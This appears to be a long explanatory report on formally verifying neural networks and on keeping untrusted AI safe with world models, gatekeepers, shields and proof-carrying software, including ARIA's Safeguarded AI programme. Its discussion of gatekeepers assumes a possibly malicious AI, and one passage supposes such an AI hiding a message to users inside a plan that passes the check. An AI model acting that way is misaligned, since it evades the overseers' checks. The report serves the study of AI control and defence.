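Many verifiers treat a network's arithmetic as exact, but computers round numbers, and different software may add the same numbers in a different order, which can change the rounded result. If the exact output is very close to the permitted limit, the deployed network's output could cross that limit even though the exact output does not. A careful guarantee has to include a margin for rounding error or model the rounding itself.

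### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing gives up certainty and in return works on networks too large for branch and bound. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a workshop funded by the US National Science Foundation, lists it among the standard ways to certify robustness. The method treats the network as a black box:

1. The developer chooses a noise level σ.
2. Software makes many copies of the input image and adds random noise, drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ, to every pixel value.
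3. The network classifies each noisy copy, and the most common answer becomes the system's answer.
4. From the votes, the software calculates a lower bound p on the probability that a noisy copy receives this answer.
5. If p is above one half, the certified radius is R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p), where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations.

Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved in 2019 that no change to the image smaller than R can alter the majority answer. A small change moves the cloud of noisy copies slightly, so the old and new clouds largely overlap. If "cat" wins by a wide margin in the old cloud, it must still win in the new one.

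Suppose pixel values run from 0 to 1, σ is 0.5, and the network classifies all 1,000 noisy copies as "cat". By the 3/n rule for clean test records, p is at least 0.997 with 95 per cent confidence, so the radius is 0.5 × 2.75, or about 1.37. With 100,000 copies, all classified as "cat", the radius rises only to about 2.

The radius limits the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so how much it lets each value change depends on the size of the image. In a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, a radius of 1.37 would allow every value to change by about 6 steps out of 255. In the larger photographs that VGG16 takes, it allows every value to change by less than one step. At a radius of 0.5, Cohen and colleagues certified the correct answer for 49 per cent of test photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images.

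The certificate is statistical because p is estimated from a sample of noisy copies. In the example, the procedure has up to a 5 per cent chance of overstating p, though more samples can reduce that risk. The sample comes from exactly the right distribution because the software generates the noise itself, which removes one weakness of ordinary testing. But the guarantee applies to the majority vote, not to the original network, so a company has to run the network hundreds or thousands of times for every answer to benefit from it.

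Text is harder to blur than an image, so researchers have adapted the method to randomly delete or replace words and measure the radius in changed words. This could protect the online shop against a fraudster who alters three words of an honest message, but not against one who writes a new message.

### How far verification is from language models

The largest network in the 2026 competition was VGG16, an image classifier from 2014 with 138 million settings. Meta's LLaMA2-70B, for which Lotfi and colleagues calculated a generalisation bound, has 70 billion, about 500 times as many. Frontier companies rarely publish the sizes of their newest models. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) examined small open models from Google and Meta, and even these have one to two billion settings.

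Some networks are harder to verify than their size suggests. Alpha-beta-CROWN proved all 18 properties of VGG16, though some of these allow only a single pixel to change. But it failed on 77 of the 200 problems for vision transformers, which are about 1,800 times smaller. Transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, multiply quantities that both depend on the input, and straight lines approximate such products poorly. The competition's vision transformers have only two or three layers, and their designers replaced one standard component to make verification easier. These networks classify about 60 per cent of images correctly.

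Memory also limits verification. Standard tools must store the network's settings and the coefficients of the linear bounds on a single graphics processor. Vorobyov and Ilyushin divided both between two processors, which halved peak memory but loosened the bounds in deeper networks. When they divided only the settings, the bounds stayed identical and peak memory fell by 34 to 39 per cent. Dividing the settings helps less in branch and bound, where the adjustable slopes for individual neurons take up most of the memory. Extra processors also don't stop the number of branches from growing exponentially.

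Choosing the region is a further problem for language. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, has a vocabulary of about 50,000 text fragments, so there are about 10⁴⁷ possible messages of ten fragments. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that a verifier that can only query the model would, in the worst case, have to try every message. Proofs become feasible only if the permitted messages have a structure that the verifier can exploit, such as a formal grammar, which the shop can't make its customers follow.

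Ladner and Althoff define a region by synonyms. For each word in a sentence, they take the numerical codes of all its synonyms and include every point between them. They then use a verifier to check how closely a simpler network imitates single layers of GPT-2. They acknowledge that current verifiers "do not scale yet to the full model", so they build a separate region for each layer from the values that reworded sentences produce there, instead of tracking one region from the text through every layer. These results don't combine into a proof about the model's answers.

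Even a perfect verifier cannot prove a property that the network lacks. GPT-2 changed its prediction of the next fragment after 21 per cent of the mildest rewordings, which replaced a single word with a synonym. Not every such change is an error, since a synonym can alter the meaning and several continuations may be acceptable. But the changes do show that the property "the prediction never changes" is false for many sentences.

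The two sentence classifiers in VNN-COMP come closer to a language task that someone might want to guarantee. One detects whether a user is asking if they are talking to a machine. A language model first converts each sentence into 30 numbers, which the small classifier then labels. The researchers collect paraphrases of each sentence, treat each paraphrase's 30 numbers as a point, and find the smallest box that contains all the points. The verifier then checks the classifier's output for every point in that box.

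Alpha-beta-CROWN disproved 662 of these 1,080 properties, although a counterexample may be a point that no actual sentence produces. Even where it proved a property, a new paraphrase could fall outside the box. The proofs also don't cover the language model that produces the 30 numbers.

### What the provable properties are worth

Even with larger and faster verifiers, developers would still have to choose a useful property to prove. For example, a network that answers "cat" to every image is perfectly robust. A robustness proof for one photograph shows that similar photographs get the same answer, but someone still has to check that the answer is right. The proof also covers only that photograph and similar ones, so for a new photograph the developer must run the verifier again or rely on a statistical estimate of how many new images would pass.

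*Science of Safe AI* objects that much work on robustness assumes "narrow and artificial threat models". Researchers usually let each pixel change by a tiny amount, but real cameras encounter rain, fog and signs that people have altered. The report adds that formal verification often can't handle properties that depend on meaning, because nobody has a formula for them. For an agent, "does no harm" is such a property, because it depends on what happens in the world after the network produces its output and can't be defined as a set of permitted output values.

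Verification researchers have responded by making the regions more realistic. One VNN-COMP set uses a second network to generate slanted versions of handwritten digits, and six tools solved all 72 problems. These proofs apply to real handwriting only to the extent that the second network generates the distortions that occur in practice. Another set covers movements of a robot's camera, and the best tools solved 99 of 100 problems. But the movements are tiny, such as a hundredth of a millimetre or 0.00025 of a degree. Verifiers can therefore handle changes other than pixel noise, but not yet changes as large as a robot would meet in an ordinary room.

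The objection is weaker where the inputs are few and have a physical meaning. Collins Aerospace supplied networks that estimate the remaining life of aircraft parts from sensor readings. Some of the properties to be checked require the estimate to stay within a given range for given readings, and others require it to move in the right direction as a reading changes. Seven tools solved all 62 problems and found counterexamples in 17. The power-grid networks predict how to run generators at a given level of demand, and the verifier checks whether the worst violation of limits on voltage or power flow stays within a tolerance. An engineer can use a proof that a property holds, and can also use a counterexample, because it identifies an exact situation to correct before installation.

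The shop could use verification in a similar way if a small network calculated a fraud score from the price, the account's age and the number of earlier refunds. A verifier could prove that the score never falls when the number of earlier refunds rises and the other inputs stay the same. This would rule out one obvious kind of mistake for every possible customer, though the score could still be inaccurate. The ceiling on refunds doesn't need such a proof, because the payment software already enforces it. Verification is most useful when the network is small, the property can be written in terms of the network's inputs and outputs, and ordinary software can't enforce that property more easily.

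## Can an untrusted AI be made safe by checking its outputs against a model of the world?

A frontier model is far too large for today's verifiers, but a safety proof doesn't have to cover the model. An operator can treat the AI as a black box, let it propose actions, and carry out only those that pass a separate safety check. The guarantee then covers the AI and the check together, as it did for the refund agent and the shop's payment software. That software only had to compare two prices, but an action with physical consequences is harder to check because someone has to predict them first.

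Dalrymple and colleagues, including the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, call this approach *guaranteed safe AI*. A world model predicts what may happen after each output. A safety specification defines which of those outcomes are acceptable. A verifier produces evidence that the system meets the specification according to the world model. Ideally, this evidence is a proof that others can check.

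The definition also requires the world model to cover every future effect that matters to the specification. Where the model can't be exact, it should allow for too many possibilities rather than too few. The acceptable level of risk should ideally come from public deliberation.

### Levels for each component

Dalrymple and colleagues grade the possible versions of each component by how much safety it would provide if it worked.

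| Level | World model | Specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions stay implicit in the training data | None | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | The opinions of human judges | Improvised tests |
| 2 | Machine-learned causal models, tested against human-made ones | Rules in ordinary language, interpreted by a black-box AI | A standard set of tests |
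| 3 | Causal models that human experts have fully audited | Handwritten formal rules for limited properties | Randomised tests built from templates |
| 4 | Models proved to be sound simplifications of physical laws | Logical rules that use neural networks to recognise some human concepts | Automated search for failures from outside |
| 5 | None, because the specification must hold in every possible world | Formal rules that AI writes and humans audit part by part | Automated search that also uses the system's internal states |
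| 6 | | Comprehensive handwritten rules | Search that would cover every input if it ran forever |
| 7 | | Everything humans might want, in every context | The same, starting where failures seem likeliest |
| 8 | | | The same, with a known limit on what remains uncovered at any time |
| 9 | | | A sound upper bound on the chance of failure, including a proof that it is zero |
| 10 | | | The same, with a proof short enough for people to read |

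A strong guarantee needs a verifier at level 8 or above, but a high grade for one component doesn't make up for a low grade in another. A flawless level 9 proof that relies on a level 1 simulator only shows how the system behaves in the simulator. The shop's ceiling on refunds hardly needs a world model, because it holds whatever the customer does.

### One action at the gatekeeper

Suppose an AI system runs the gates of a reservoir above a town. The specification is that the water must never rise above 10 metres. According to the world model, rain and rivers raise the water by at most 0.5 metres an hour. The gates take an hour to open and may release nothing during that time. Once open, they lower the water by at least 0.1 metres an hour, even in the heaviest rain. They can close immediately.

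The water stands at 8.8 metres, and the AI proposes to keep the gates shut for another hour to store water. The gatekeeper, the component that decides whether a proposal takes effect, makes three calculations:

1. In an hour the water could reach 9.3 metres.
2. This is below 10 metres, so the hour itself is safe.
3. If the gates then began to open, the water could reach 9.8 metres before it started to fall. The system could still recover, so the gatekeeper accepts the proposal.

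If the water is at 9.2 metres, the gatekeeper has to reject the same proposal. The water could rise to 9.7 metres in an hour, which is still safe, but it could then reach 10.2 metres before the gates were fully open. The AI may submit a different plan, but if it has no acceptable one in time, the gatekeeper runs a simple backup program that opens the gates immediately. The water then peaks at no more than 9.7 metres.

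This fallback works from any level up to 9.5 metres, and the gatekeeper never lets the AI raise the water above that level with the gates shut. The town is therefore safe even if every proposal is malicious, as long as the world model is accurate and the gates respond correctly to the gatekeeper's commands.

Nora Ammann, now at ARIA, describes this kind of design in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025) as a "black-box simplex architecture", in which an untrusted advanced controller works alongside a conservative one. The gatekeeper may need to look only two steps ahead, because it only has to confirm that the conservative controller could still take over. But engineers must first prove that the conservative controller works from every state they count as recoverable.

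The gatekeeper may not be able to work out the consequences of a complicated plan itself. Steve Omohundro, a co-author of the framework, suggested in a comment on Ammann's post that the AI should submit a proof with each plan. The gatekeeper would only have to check the proof, which is usually far easier than finding one. LawZero, a nonprofit that Bengio founded, plans a guardrail that would instead estimate the probability of harm.

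### Shields in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error which actions bring rewards. Researchers can add a small gatekeeper called a shield, which blocks dangerous actions during training as well as afterwards. For a system with a limited number of states, a program can construct the shield automatically:

1. It lists every state, the available actions, and every result each action could have.
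2. It deletes the unsafe states.
3. It deletes any state in which every available action could lead to a deleted state, and repeats this until there are no more to delete.
4. In the remaining states, it blocks every action that could lead to a deleted state.

For the reservoir, the program first deletes all states in which the water is above 10 metres. It then deletes the states in which the gates are shut and the water is above 9.5 metres, because the water could pass 10 metres even if the gates began to open at once. The next round deletes nothing. The finished shield stops the AI from closing the gates or keeping them shut when the water is above 9 metres. Below that level, the AI can take any action.

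As with the refund ceiling, the operator can replace the AI without a new proof. The difficulty is the number of states, since a system with ten quantities that can each take 100 values needs a list of 10²⁰ entries. A shield of this kind also treats every possible accident alike, however unlikely, so if every available action carries a one-in-a-billion risk of an accident, the shield has to block every action.

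### Certificates for systems that involve chance

Engineers can avoid listing states by finding a certificate, here a function that assigns a number to every state. *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (2025) distinguishes the certificate from the proof rule, which sets the conditions the function must meet to prove a given kind of property.

The best-known example in control engineering is the Lyapunov function, which engineers usually design by hand from a system's energy. A marble rolling in a bowl keeps losing energy to friction, so we know it must settle at the bottom without calculating its path. A barrier certificate applies similar reasoning to safety. Its value starts below a threshold, can't rise, and is above the threshold in every unsafe state, so the system can never reach an unsafe state.

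Where chance plays a part, the value may sometimes rise, as long as it doesn't rise on average. Mathematicians call such a quantity a supermartingale. A function V certifies safety if it meets three conditions:

V(x) ≥ 0 in every state x

V(x) ≥ 1 in every unsafe state

E[V(next state)] ≤ V(x) in every state that isn't unsafe

Here E is the average over everything that could happen in the next step. It follows that:

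P(the system ever reaches an unsafe state) ≤ V(starting state)

The bound follows from averaging V over every possible history of the system, with each history stopped if it reaches an unsafe state. Since V never rises on average, this average never exceeds V's starting value. V is at least 1 in every history that has stopped in an unsafe state and at least 0 in all the others, so the share of unsafe histories can't exceed the starting value either. This is true after any number of steps, so the bound has no time limit.

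Take a counter that starts at 1 and moves up or down by 1 with equal probability. It stops for good if it reaches 0, and 100 is unsafe. Let V(x) = x/100. This is never negative, and it equals 1 at 100. For any number in between, its average after the next step is:

½ × (x + 1)/100 + ½ × (x − 1)/100 = x/100

The average doesn't rise, so the chance of ever reaching 100 is at most V(1), or 1 per cent. In this example, the bound is also the exact probability. The proof takes one line of algebra and applies to every position and to histories of any length.

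### What a wrong world model costs

Now suppose the counter really moves up 51 per cent of the time. The average of V rises by 0.0002 at each step, which breaks the third condition. With r = 49/51, the true probability of reaching 100 is:

(1 − r) / (1 − r¹⁰⁰) ≈ 0.04

The risk is about 4 per cent, four times the certified figure, even though the proof contains no mistake. If the upward chance were 55 per cent, the risk would be 18 per cent. Small errors like these are hard to notice because, even after 10,000 observed steps, the usual margin of error on the upward chance is about one percentage point.

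A cautious engineer could assume only that the chance of an upward step never exceeds 51 per cent. The function V(x) = (1 − rˣ)/(1 − r¹⁰⁰) then meets all three conditions for any chance up to that limit, even if that chance changes from step to step, and gives a bound of 4 per cent. If the counter is fair, the bound is four times the true risk.

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest a way to allow for errors in the model. If the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, a property proved for n steps should hold in reality with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε at one in 10,000, this lower bound is 99.9 per cent for ten steps and 90 per cent for 1,000, which is a good reason to verify short periods. But someone still has to justify the value of ε, and if the evidence comes from past observations, it has the same weaknesses as ordinary testing.

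### Training networks to find certificates

V is easy to find for a counter but much harder to find for a system with many interacting parts. Researchers therefore train a small neural network to act as the certificate. A solver searches for any state in which the network violates the conditions. If it finds one, the researchers add that state to the training data, retrain the network and run the solver again. Poor training can waste time, but it can't produce a false proof if the solver works correctly.

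In *Neural Model Checking* (2024), Giacobbe, Kroening and colleagues applied this method to computer hardware designs, with some funding from ARIA. They wanted to prove, for example, that a memory buffer will always eventually fill up again. Their certificates are ranking functions, whose value must fall at every step until the awaited event happens. In a small example, the value counts down from 8 to 1 as the buffer fills. Since the value can't fall forever, the buffer must become full.

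Each network was small, with two hidden layers of eight and five neurons. Within five hours per task, the method proved 180 of 194 properties, or 93 per cent. The better of two commercial tools proved 156, and the academic tools nuXmv and ABC proved 117 and 57. Training usually took less than five minutes, but the solver's check took longer than training in 97 per cent of tasks.

The 194 tasks came from only ten designs, which the researchers varied in size, so the 93 per cent figure is weak evidence of how the method would perform on other designs. Training failed on every task from one of the ten, a display controller, although the commercial tool solved them all. Hardware also avoids most of the difficulty with world models, because the design file describes exactly how the circuit should behave.

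For physical movement, Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (*Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees*, 2022) introduced a supermartingale that also proves a system reaches its target. Its value must fall on average by at least a fixed amount at each step until the system arrives. They tested it on three control tasks with random disturbances.

A year later, Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues applied the method to a simulated agent crossing a square of nine rooms (*Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control Systems with Formal Guarantees*, 2023). Two numbers describe the agent's position, and random noise disturbs every move. When they trained one controller for the whole journey, the agent occasionally hit a wall, and their program could not certify the controller. They then divided the journey into shorter trips between rooms and allowed up to four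 hours to train and certify a controller for each trip.

This produced a certified route of three trips, but the guarantees were weak. The certified chance of success was 75.1 per cent for one trip to a neighbouring room, and 57.7 per cent for a trip two rooms along. The bounds multiply, so three trips at 75 per cent each would give only 42 per cent for the whole journey. The real success rate is probably much higher, since none of the simulated journeys the researchers plotted along the route hit a wall, but an operator who needs a guarantee can rely only on the certified figure.

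Žikelić and colleagues also derived a tighter formula, which uses the fact that the agent can move only a limited distance per step. In one illustration, it raises a certificate's guarantee from 99 per cent to 99.87 per cent. Their method assumes that engineers know the equations of motion and the distribution of the noise.

### Can anyone build an adequate world model?

Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols and can't guarantee what happens in the physical world. Engineers used a formal tool to check the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. The check ruled out certain programming errors, but it didn't cover the descent or a short circuit in the computer. Dickson cites an analysis that attributes about 20 per cent of the risk of failure on Mars missions to software, so verifying the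 software wouldn't reduce the other 80 per cent.

He considers biology even less promising. He argues that predicting whether a new virus would harm people would require simulating a human body of about 36 trillion cells for years. In 2022, researchers simulated one very simple cell for 20 minutes of its life. A simulation would also need detailed measurements of the body as a starting point, and mapping just a millionth of a human brain produced 1.4 petabytes of data.

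Ammann replies that a model has to be sound but not exact. It can establish that a temperature stays below 50 degrees without predicting the temperature. The reservoir's gatekeeper needs only a limit on how fast the water can rise, not a weather forecast. For viruses, she suggests checking whether any viral protein could help the virus enter a human cell. She accepts that this test would also reject some useful gene therapies and that it is too hard to carry out at present.

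Omohundro proposes a simpler approach for machines that make DNA, in which a biosafety board would approve a list of safe sequences and the machine would refuse to make any others. This avoids the need to predict biology, but only for sequences that the board has already assessed. Dickson's harder version of the task also has a basis in the framework paper, where one example calls for an AI that verifies the risk of any given sequence.

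Dalrymple and colleagues add that if an AI can carry out complicated and dangerous plans reliably, an accurate world model must be possible. This argument is weak because the AI needs to know only one way to cause harm, while a model used to prevent harm has to cover every way. The AI's knowledge might also exist only in a neural network that nobody can audit. Their stronger argument is that every safety method relies on assumptions, and an explicit model lets regulators and anyone else challenge those assumptions, such as the figure of 0.5 metres an hour.

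Ammann also proposes a monitor that compares the model's predictions with events and switches to the fallback if they disagree. This helps only if the fallback still works despite the model's error. Suppose the AI keeps the gates shut at 9 metres and a storm raises the water by 0.7 metres an hour. After an hour the water is at 9.7 metres and the monitor detects the problem, but the water reaches 10.4 metres before the gates are open. The fallback fails because its proof relies on the same wrong figure. In their example of a driverless car, Dalrymple and colleagues propose giving the backup system its own world model with weaker assumptions.

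The reply about soundness works for dams, power grids and other systems where engineers know the physical limits and can leave wide safety margins, but not for systems whose safety depends on how individual people react. A model that allows for any human response is sound, but a gatekeeper using it would reject almost everything, since some response could always lead to harm. Ammann largely accepts this limit. She recommends the approach for fields with a solid scientific basis and no chaotic dynamics, and doesn't consider it promising for chatbots.

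An AI might also hide a message to its users, or some other harmful effect, inside a plan that passes the check. Ammann suggests requiring a proof that the plan is the only correct one. The AI could then only submit that plan or decline, which conveys at most one bit. Few practical tasks have just one correct answer, and a commenter asked how much economically valuable work would qualify. Ammann's weaker alternative is to limit the number of acceptable plans the AI can choose from. If there are 1,024, its choice can convey up to ten bits.

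### Can anyone specify harm?

Even with a perfect world model, someone still has to specify which outcomes the gatekeeper should prevent. Dickson gives the example of misinformation: a genuine photograph can mislead people when shown out of context. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that a rule against "harmful" advice would be very hard to formalise, partly because people disagree about borderline cases.

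Using a measurable substitute for harm can fail the same way as rewarding the refund agent for customer satisfaction, a pattern known as Goodhart's law. Developers could try to learn the specification from people's choices, but even with unlimited data, different sets of preferences can often explain the same choices.

One reply is to specify the behaviour of the whole system rather than that of its parts. A carmaker can define a collision, even though nobody has a formal definition of what a pedestrian looks like in a camera image. Ammann similarly proposes to rule out dangerous states in a particular setting without describing everything that people value. These are good replies where the harm has a physical boundary, but the rules can still leave something out. For example, an AI that kept the gates open all summer would satisfy the 10-metre rule but leave the town without drinking water.

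Ammann also argues that a gatekeeper with a fallback doesn't need a complete definition of safety, because it checks only whether the system can recover. This makes the proofs easier but still requires a specification. The reservoir's recoverable levels follow from the 10-metre limit, which someone had to choose. Nobody has an equivalent limit for a general-purpose assistant, so Dickson's objection still applies.

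### Are the guarantees worth their cost?

Dickson expects any guarantees about the physical world to be rough and to cover only short periods. He finds an estimate that a DNA machine makes a dangerous pathogen 1 per cent of the time much less interesting than a guarantee that it never does. Ammann answers that some claims between certainty and a rough estimate are useful, such as a proof that a probability can't exceed 1 per cent. The supermartingale bound shows she is right in principle, but in the nine-room experiment the certified figure was weak even though the system was very simple.

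Short periods are less of a problem. An operator can renew the approval every hour, as the reservoir's gatekeeper does, provided there is always a safe state to return to. Dalrymple and colleagues note that switching off a moving car's controller would itself be dangerous, so the backup controller has to bring the car to a safe state. Some actions have no fallback. If an agent publishes a password, for example, the backup controller cannot make it secret again.

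In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, objects that even small AI models are far too large to verify. Ammann agrees, but replies that the framework doesn't require verifying them. Ammann is right, because a gatekeeper checks each proposed action without relying on any property of the network that produced it.

Hatfield-Dodds also objects that a world model only shifts the problem, because developers must then show that the model matches reality. He would rather they spent the time analysing specific threats. In a comment on Ammann's post, he adds that monitoring would be pointless if a real guarantee existed. But the guarantee holds only under certain conditions, and monitoring is a way to check them. He has a stronger case against the name "guaranteed safe", which could lead people to forget those conditions.

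The method mainly requires expert labour. Ammann expects AI assistants to help write world models and specifications, and reports that AI systems' success rate on one benchmark of formal mathematics rose from 26 to 63 per cent in about a year. These figures are from early 2025 and AI has improved at mathematics since, but this progress doesn't address Dickson's objection. He had already accepted that AI would help with proofs, but doubted that it would help enough with modelling and specification before superintelligence arrived. Ammann wants human experts to audit the assistants' work for errors and deliberate traps. The speed of that audit may limit how quickly anyone can extend the method to new fields.

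### Competition from less constrained systems

Hatfield-Dodds doubts that explicit, verified software can match machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best. He also considers it unstable to release AI only as a tool that answers questions, because a user can turn the tool into an agent by repeatedly asking it for the best next action and sending the answer to a robot.

The first of these points doesn't count against gatekeepers, because they can work with the most capable model available. Omohundro makes the same reply and proposes putting gatekeepers in front of critical equipment to restrict any AI that tries to use it. Dalrymple and colleagues expect the cost per system to fall, because developers could reuse specifications and verification methods for each new AI.

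Even with reuse, the gatekeeper still blocks some useful actions. The reservoir's operator can't keep the gates shut above 9 metres, even in weeks when the extra water would be valuable and the real danger is slight. A rival without a gatekeeper could store more water and sell more electricity until a flood occurred. The gatekeeper also can't restrain an AI that someone runs without one. A guarantee could still win customers where an accident would be very expensive, but for an ordinary office assistant the less constrained product has the advantage.

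Hatfield-Dodds objects that advocates cite the dangers of general-purpose AI to show that the approach is important, but cite closed, well-understood fields to show that it is feasible. Ammann answers that many narrow applications could together provide broad protection, especially if they secured power grids, water supplies and software against attack. Securing those systems would limit the damage a dangerous AI could do through them, but it wouldn't limit what a general-purpose model does elsewhere.

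He also called the proposals "vaporware" and asked for a demonstration. Another commenter thought this unfair because the framework was less than a year old and projects funded by ARIA and others would soon test it. Much of that effort has since moved to software, whose behaviour is easier to model than that of a river or a person.

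## Why has much of the effort moved to software that comes with a proof?

Software is easier to model than a river because a programming language has exact rules. A proof about a program still depends on the computer working properly. For decades such proofs were too expensive for all but a few programs, but language models have made them much cheaper. These models can also help attackers find security flaws, so demand for software without such flaws has grown.

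### How ARIA changed its plan

ARIA's £59 million Safeguarded AI programme started in mid-2024 and is due to end in late 2027. The table compares the original plan with the current one, as ARIA and Ammann describe them.

| Part of the programme | Plan of 2024 | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | Mathematical languages and software for world models, specifications and proofs | Fully funded, with a wider scope and the £18m first meant for machine learning |
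| Machine learning | £18m for one nonprofit to develop AI that uses the tools | Cancelled |
| Applications | Gatekeepers for energy networks, clinical trials and telecommunications | Security-critical software, with a call open to new teams |

ARIA wanted the nonprofit to have strong governance and security, and it funded up to five teams to spend three and a half months preparing full proposals. In November 2025, shortly before the deadline, it cancelled the competition. Dalrymple explained why in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). Every frontier model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. He now thought commercial models would soon have many of the abilities he wanted the nonprofit to develop, and he would probably have rejected every application.

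In 2026 ARIA also dropped the next round of applications in energy, medicine and similar fields. Those projects were meant to show a safer way of offering powerful AI than a general-purpose chat service. This would have mattered most if companies had kept their riskiest models from the public, but ARIA concluded that they had not.

Ammann then took over from Dalrymple as director and published a second thesis for the programme in May 2026. The first thesis, from 2024, was meant to build a consensus that powerful AI should run only behind gatekeepers, which would have restricted what it can do. Ammann judges that a timely international agreement of this kind has become less likely, and she aims instead to make society more resilient. She assumes that attackers will have powerful AI and wants to strengthen their targets.

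Cybersecurity comes first partly because results come quickly there, and it has also become urgent. On 22 October 2026, governments and companies around the world shut down websites after AI models found critical flaws in the programming language PHP, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

### What ARIA's money has produced

The published results are mostly mathematical, including the neural certificates that Giacobbe and colleagues trained for hardware designs. Matteo Capucci and David Jaz Myers, who both hold ARIA grants, published a paper in April 2026 on combining Lyapunov functions for the parts of a system into one for the whole. Such methods matter because nobody can find a single certificate for an entire power grid by hand.

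ARIA's *Funded projects* lists at least 18 theory projects, of which at least seven had closed by September 2026. The theory projects are together meant to produce a dissertation-length definition of languages for world models, specifications and certificates. In May 2026, Ammann still described this definition as a goal of the programme.

On the applied side, a team called SAILS studied supply chains for medicines. It interviewed more than 80 supply chain workers, built mathematical models of the processes and picked out the most promising uses of AI. In June 2026 it was working with industrial partners to build and test products.

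The rest is still planned. Ammann wants a common mathematical language for software and physical systems, and a database that stores a theorem only with a valid proof. She compares the idea to the relational model of 1970, the basis of SQL databases. Dalrymple's preferred demonstration was a formally verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control, which now use the internet to send signals that once ran on dedicated wires.

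ARIA's first cybersecurity call closed in July 2026, but ARIA had not announced the winners by early December. It is inviting further teams to work in eight-week sprints, with a separate team attacking each verified system. The goal of the 2024 plan was to demonstrate an AI system in use with a quantitative safety guarantee, and none of the outputs so far is such a system.

### How a program can carry a proof

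Suppose the online shop wants a program that sorts refund requests by amount, so that a clerk can review the largest ones together. It could obtain a proven program in four steps:

1. A person writes or approves a specification in a formal language.
2. An AI writes a program, along with a proof that the program meets the specification for every possible list of refunds.
3. A separate program, the checker, tests whether each step of the proof follows from the rules of logic and of the programming language.
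4. If every step is valid, the shop can install the program. If not, the checker reports the error and the AI tries again.

The AI might choose insertion sort, which takes the refunds one at a time and inserts each into its place in an ordered list. The proof begins with the empty list, which is in order. It then shows that inserting one refund into an ordered list produces another ordered list. By induction, the program works for lists of any length.

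The shop doesn't have to trust the AI, because a false proof contains at least one step that the checker rejects. Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, claims that a checker can be written in 300 lines of Python (Tegmark (2025), in *Provably Safe AI*).

The tools differ in how much the user has to trust. Lean, a language for both programs and proofs, has a small core that checks every proof. According to *Lean* (de Moura, 2026), users can also export proofs and check them independently. Dafny, another verification language, and Verus, a tool for programs written in Rust, pass the logical steps to an automatic solver. This saves the author a lot of work, but the solver is a large program, and an error in it could let a false proof through.

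### A sorting program that loses the refunds

A valid proof can still certify a useless program. Suppose the shop's specification requires only that the output is in order:

for all positions i < j: output[i] ≤ output[j]

A program that ignores its input and always returns an empty list meets this specification, because an empty list has no two items that could be out of order. The checker correctly accepts the proof, even though the shop loses every refund request.

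The shop can add conditions, but several obvious ones still allow wrong results. The table shows what a program could return for refunds of £30, £10 and £10. The conditions in each row also apply to the rows below it.

| Condition added | An output that passes |
|---|---|
| The output is in order | an empty list |
| It has as many items as the input | 0, 0, 0 |
| Every value in the output occurs in the input | 10, 10, 10 |
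| Every value in the input occurs in the output | 10, 30, 30 |
| Every value occurs equally often in both | 10, 10, 30 |

Only the last row forces the right answer. Its condition requires the output to be a rearrangement of the input, so the three conditions before it are no longer needed.

This specification may still leave out things the shop wants. If each amount belongs to a customer, the clerk may expect the older of the two £10 refund requests to come first, but the specification allows either order. It also sets no time limit, so a program that takes a year to sort the list would pass.

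Experts can miss gaps in a specification too. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) describes a specification that GPT-4 wrote for a program that finds the elements two lists share. It required every element in the result to occur in both lists and none to occur twice. Expert reviewers labelled the specification "strong", but an empty list satisfies it because it doesn't require the result to include the shared elements.

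Software can find some of these gaps before anyone writes the program. It takes an example with a known correct answer, changes the answer, and tests whether the specification rejects the changed version. If it replaces 10, 10, 30 with an empty list, the shop's first specification still accepts the result, so the specification is incomplete. In the evaluation Lahiri reports, these automated checks found three specifications that people had mislabelled and two that were inconsistent. But the software finds only the gaps that its examples and changes expose.

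Another approach is to ask the user about examples. A tool called TiCoder looks for inputs on which several AI-written programs give different outputs, then asks the user which output they want. In a small study with 15 professional developers, the share of AI-written code that they correctly judged to be right or wrong rose from 40 to 84 per cent. Approving an example is much easier than reading formal logic, but a handful of examples can't cover every case. Lahiri concludes that only the user can say whether a specification is correct.

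### Verified software before language models

A few teams proved important software correct by hand. seL4 is a microkernel, the innermost part of an operating system, which keeps programs from interfering with one another. CompCert is a compiler, which translates source code into machine instructions, and its proof shows that the translation preserves what the source program does. Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* puts the effort at twenty years for seL4 and six for CompCert, probably meaning person-years.

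The HACMS programme at DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, tested whether such software could withstand attack. Ammann writes that verified components, including seL4, held up under sustained attempts to break into real systems, one of them a manned helicopter. This is valuable evidence because attackers may try things that the specification doesn't mention, and a proof alone can't show that those attacks will fail.

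At a DARPA event in June 2025, Kathleen Fisher, who led HACMS and is now ARIA's chief executive, called formal methods "tried-and-true technology that is ready for widespread adoption" (Daigle, 2025, *DARPA convenes colloquium to advance rigorous cybersecurity techniques*). At the same event, DARPA offered defence contractors seed money to try them. Contractors still needed the incentive a decade after HACMS, probably more because of the cost than because they doubted the results. According to Ammann, the effort of proving software correct has scaled poorly with the software's size.

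### The vericoding benchmark

*A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) measured how much of this work language models could take over. Most of the researchers, who include Tegmark, work at the Beneficial AI Foundation, a nonprofit. They use "vericoding" to mean producing a program from a formal specification, with a proof that the program meets it, in contrast to "vibe coding", where a user describes a program in ordinary language and accepts whatever the AI writes.

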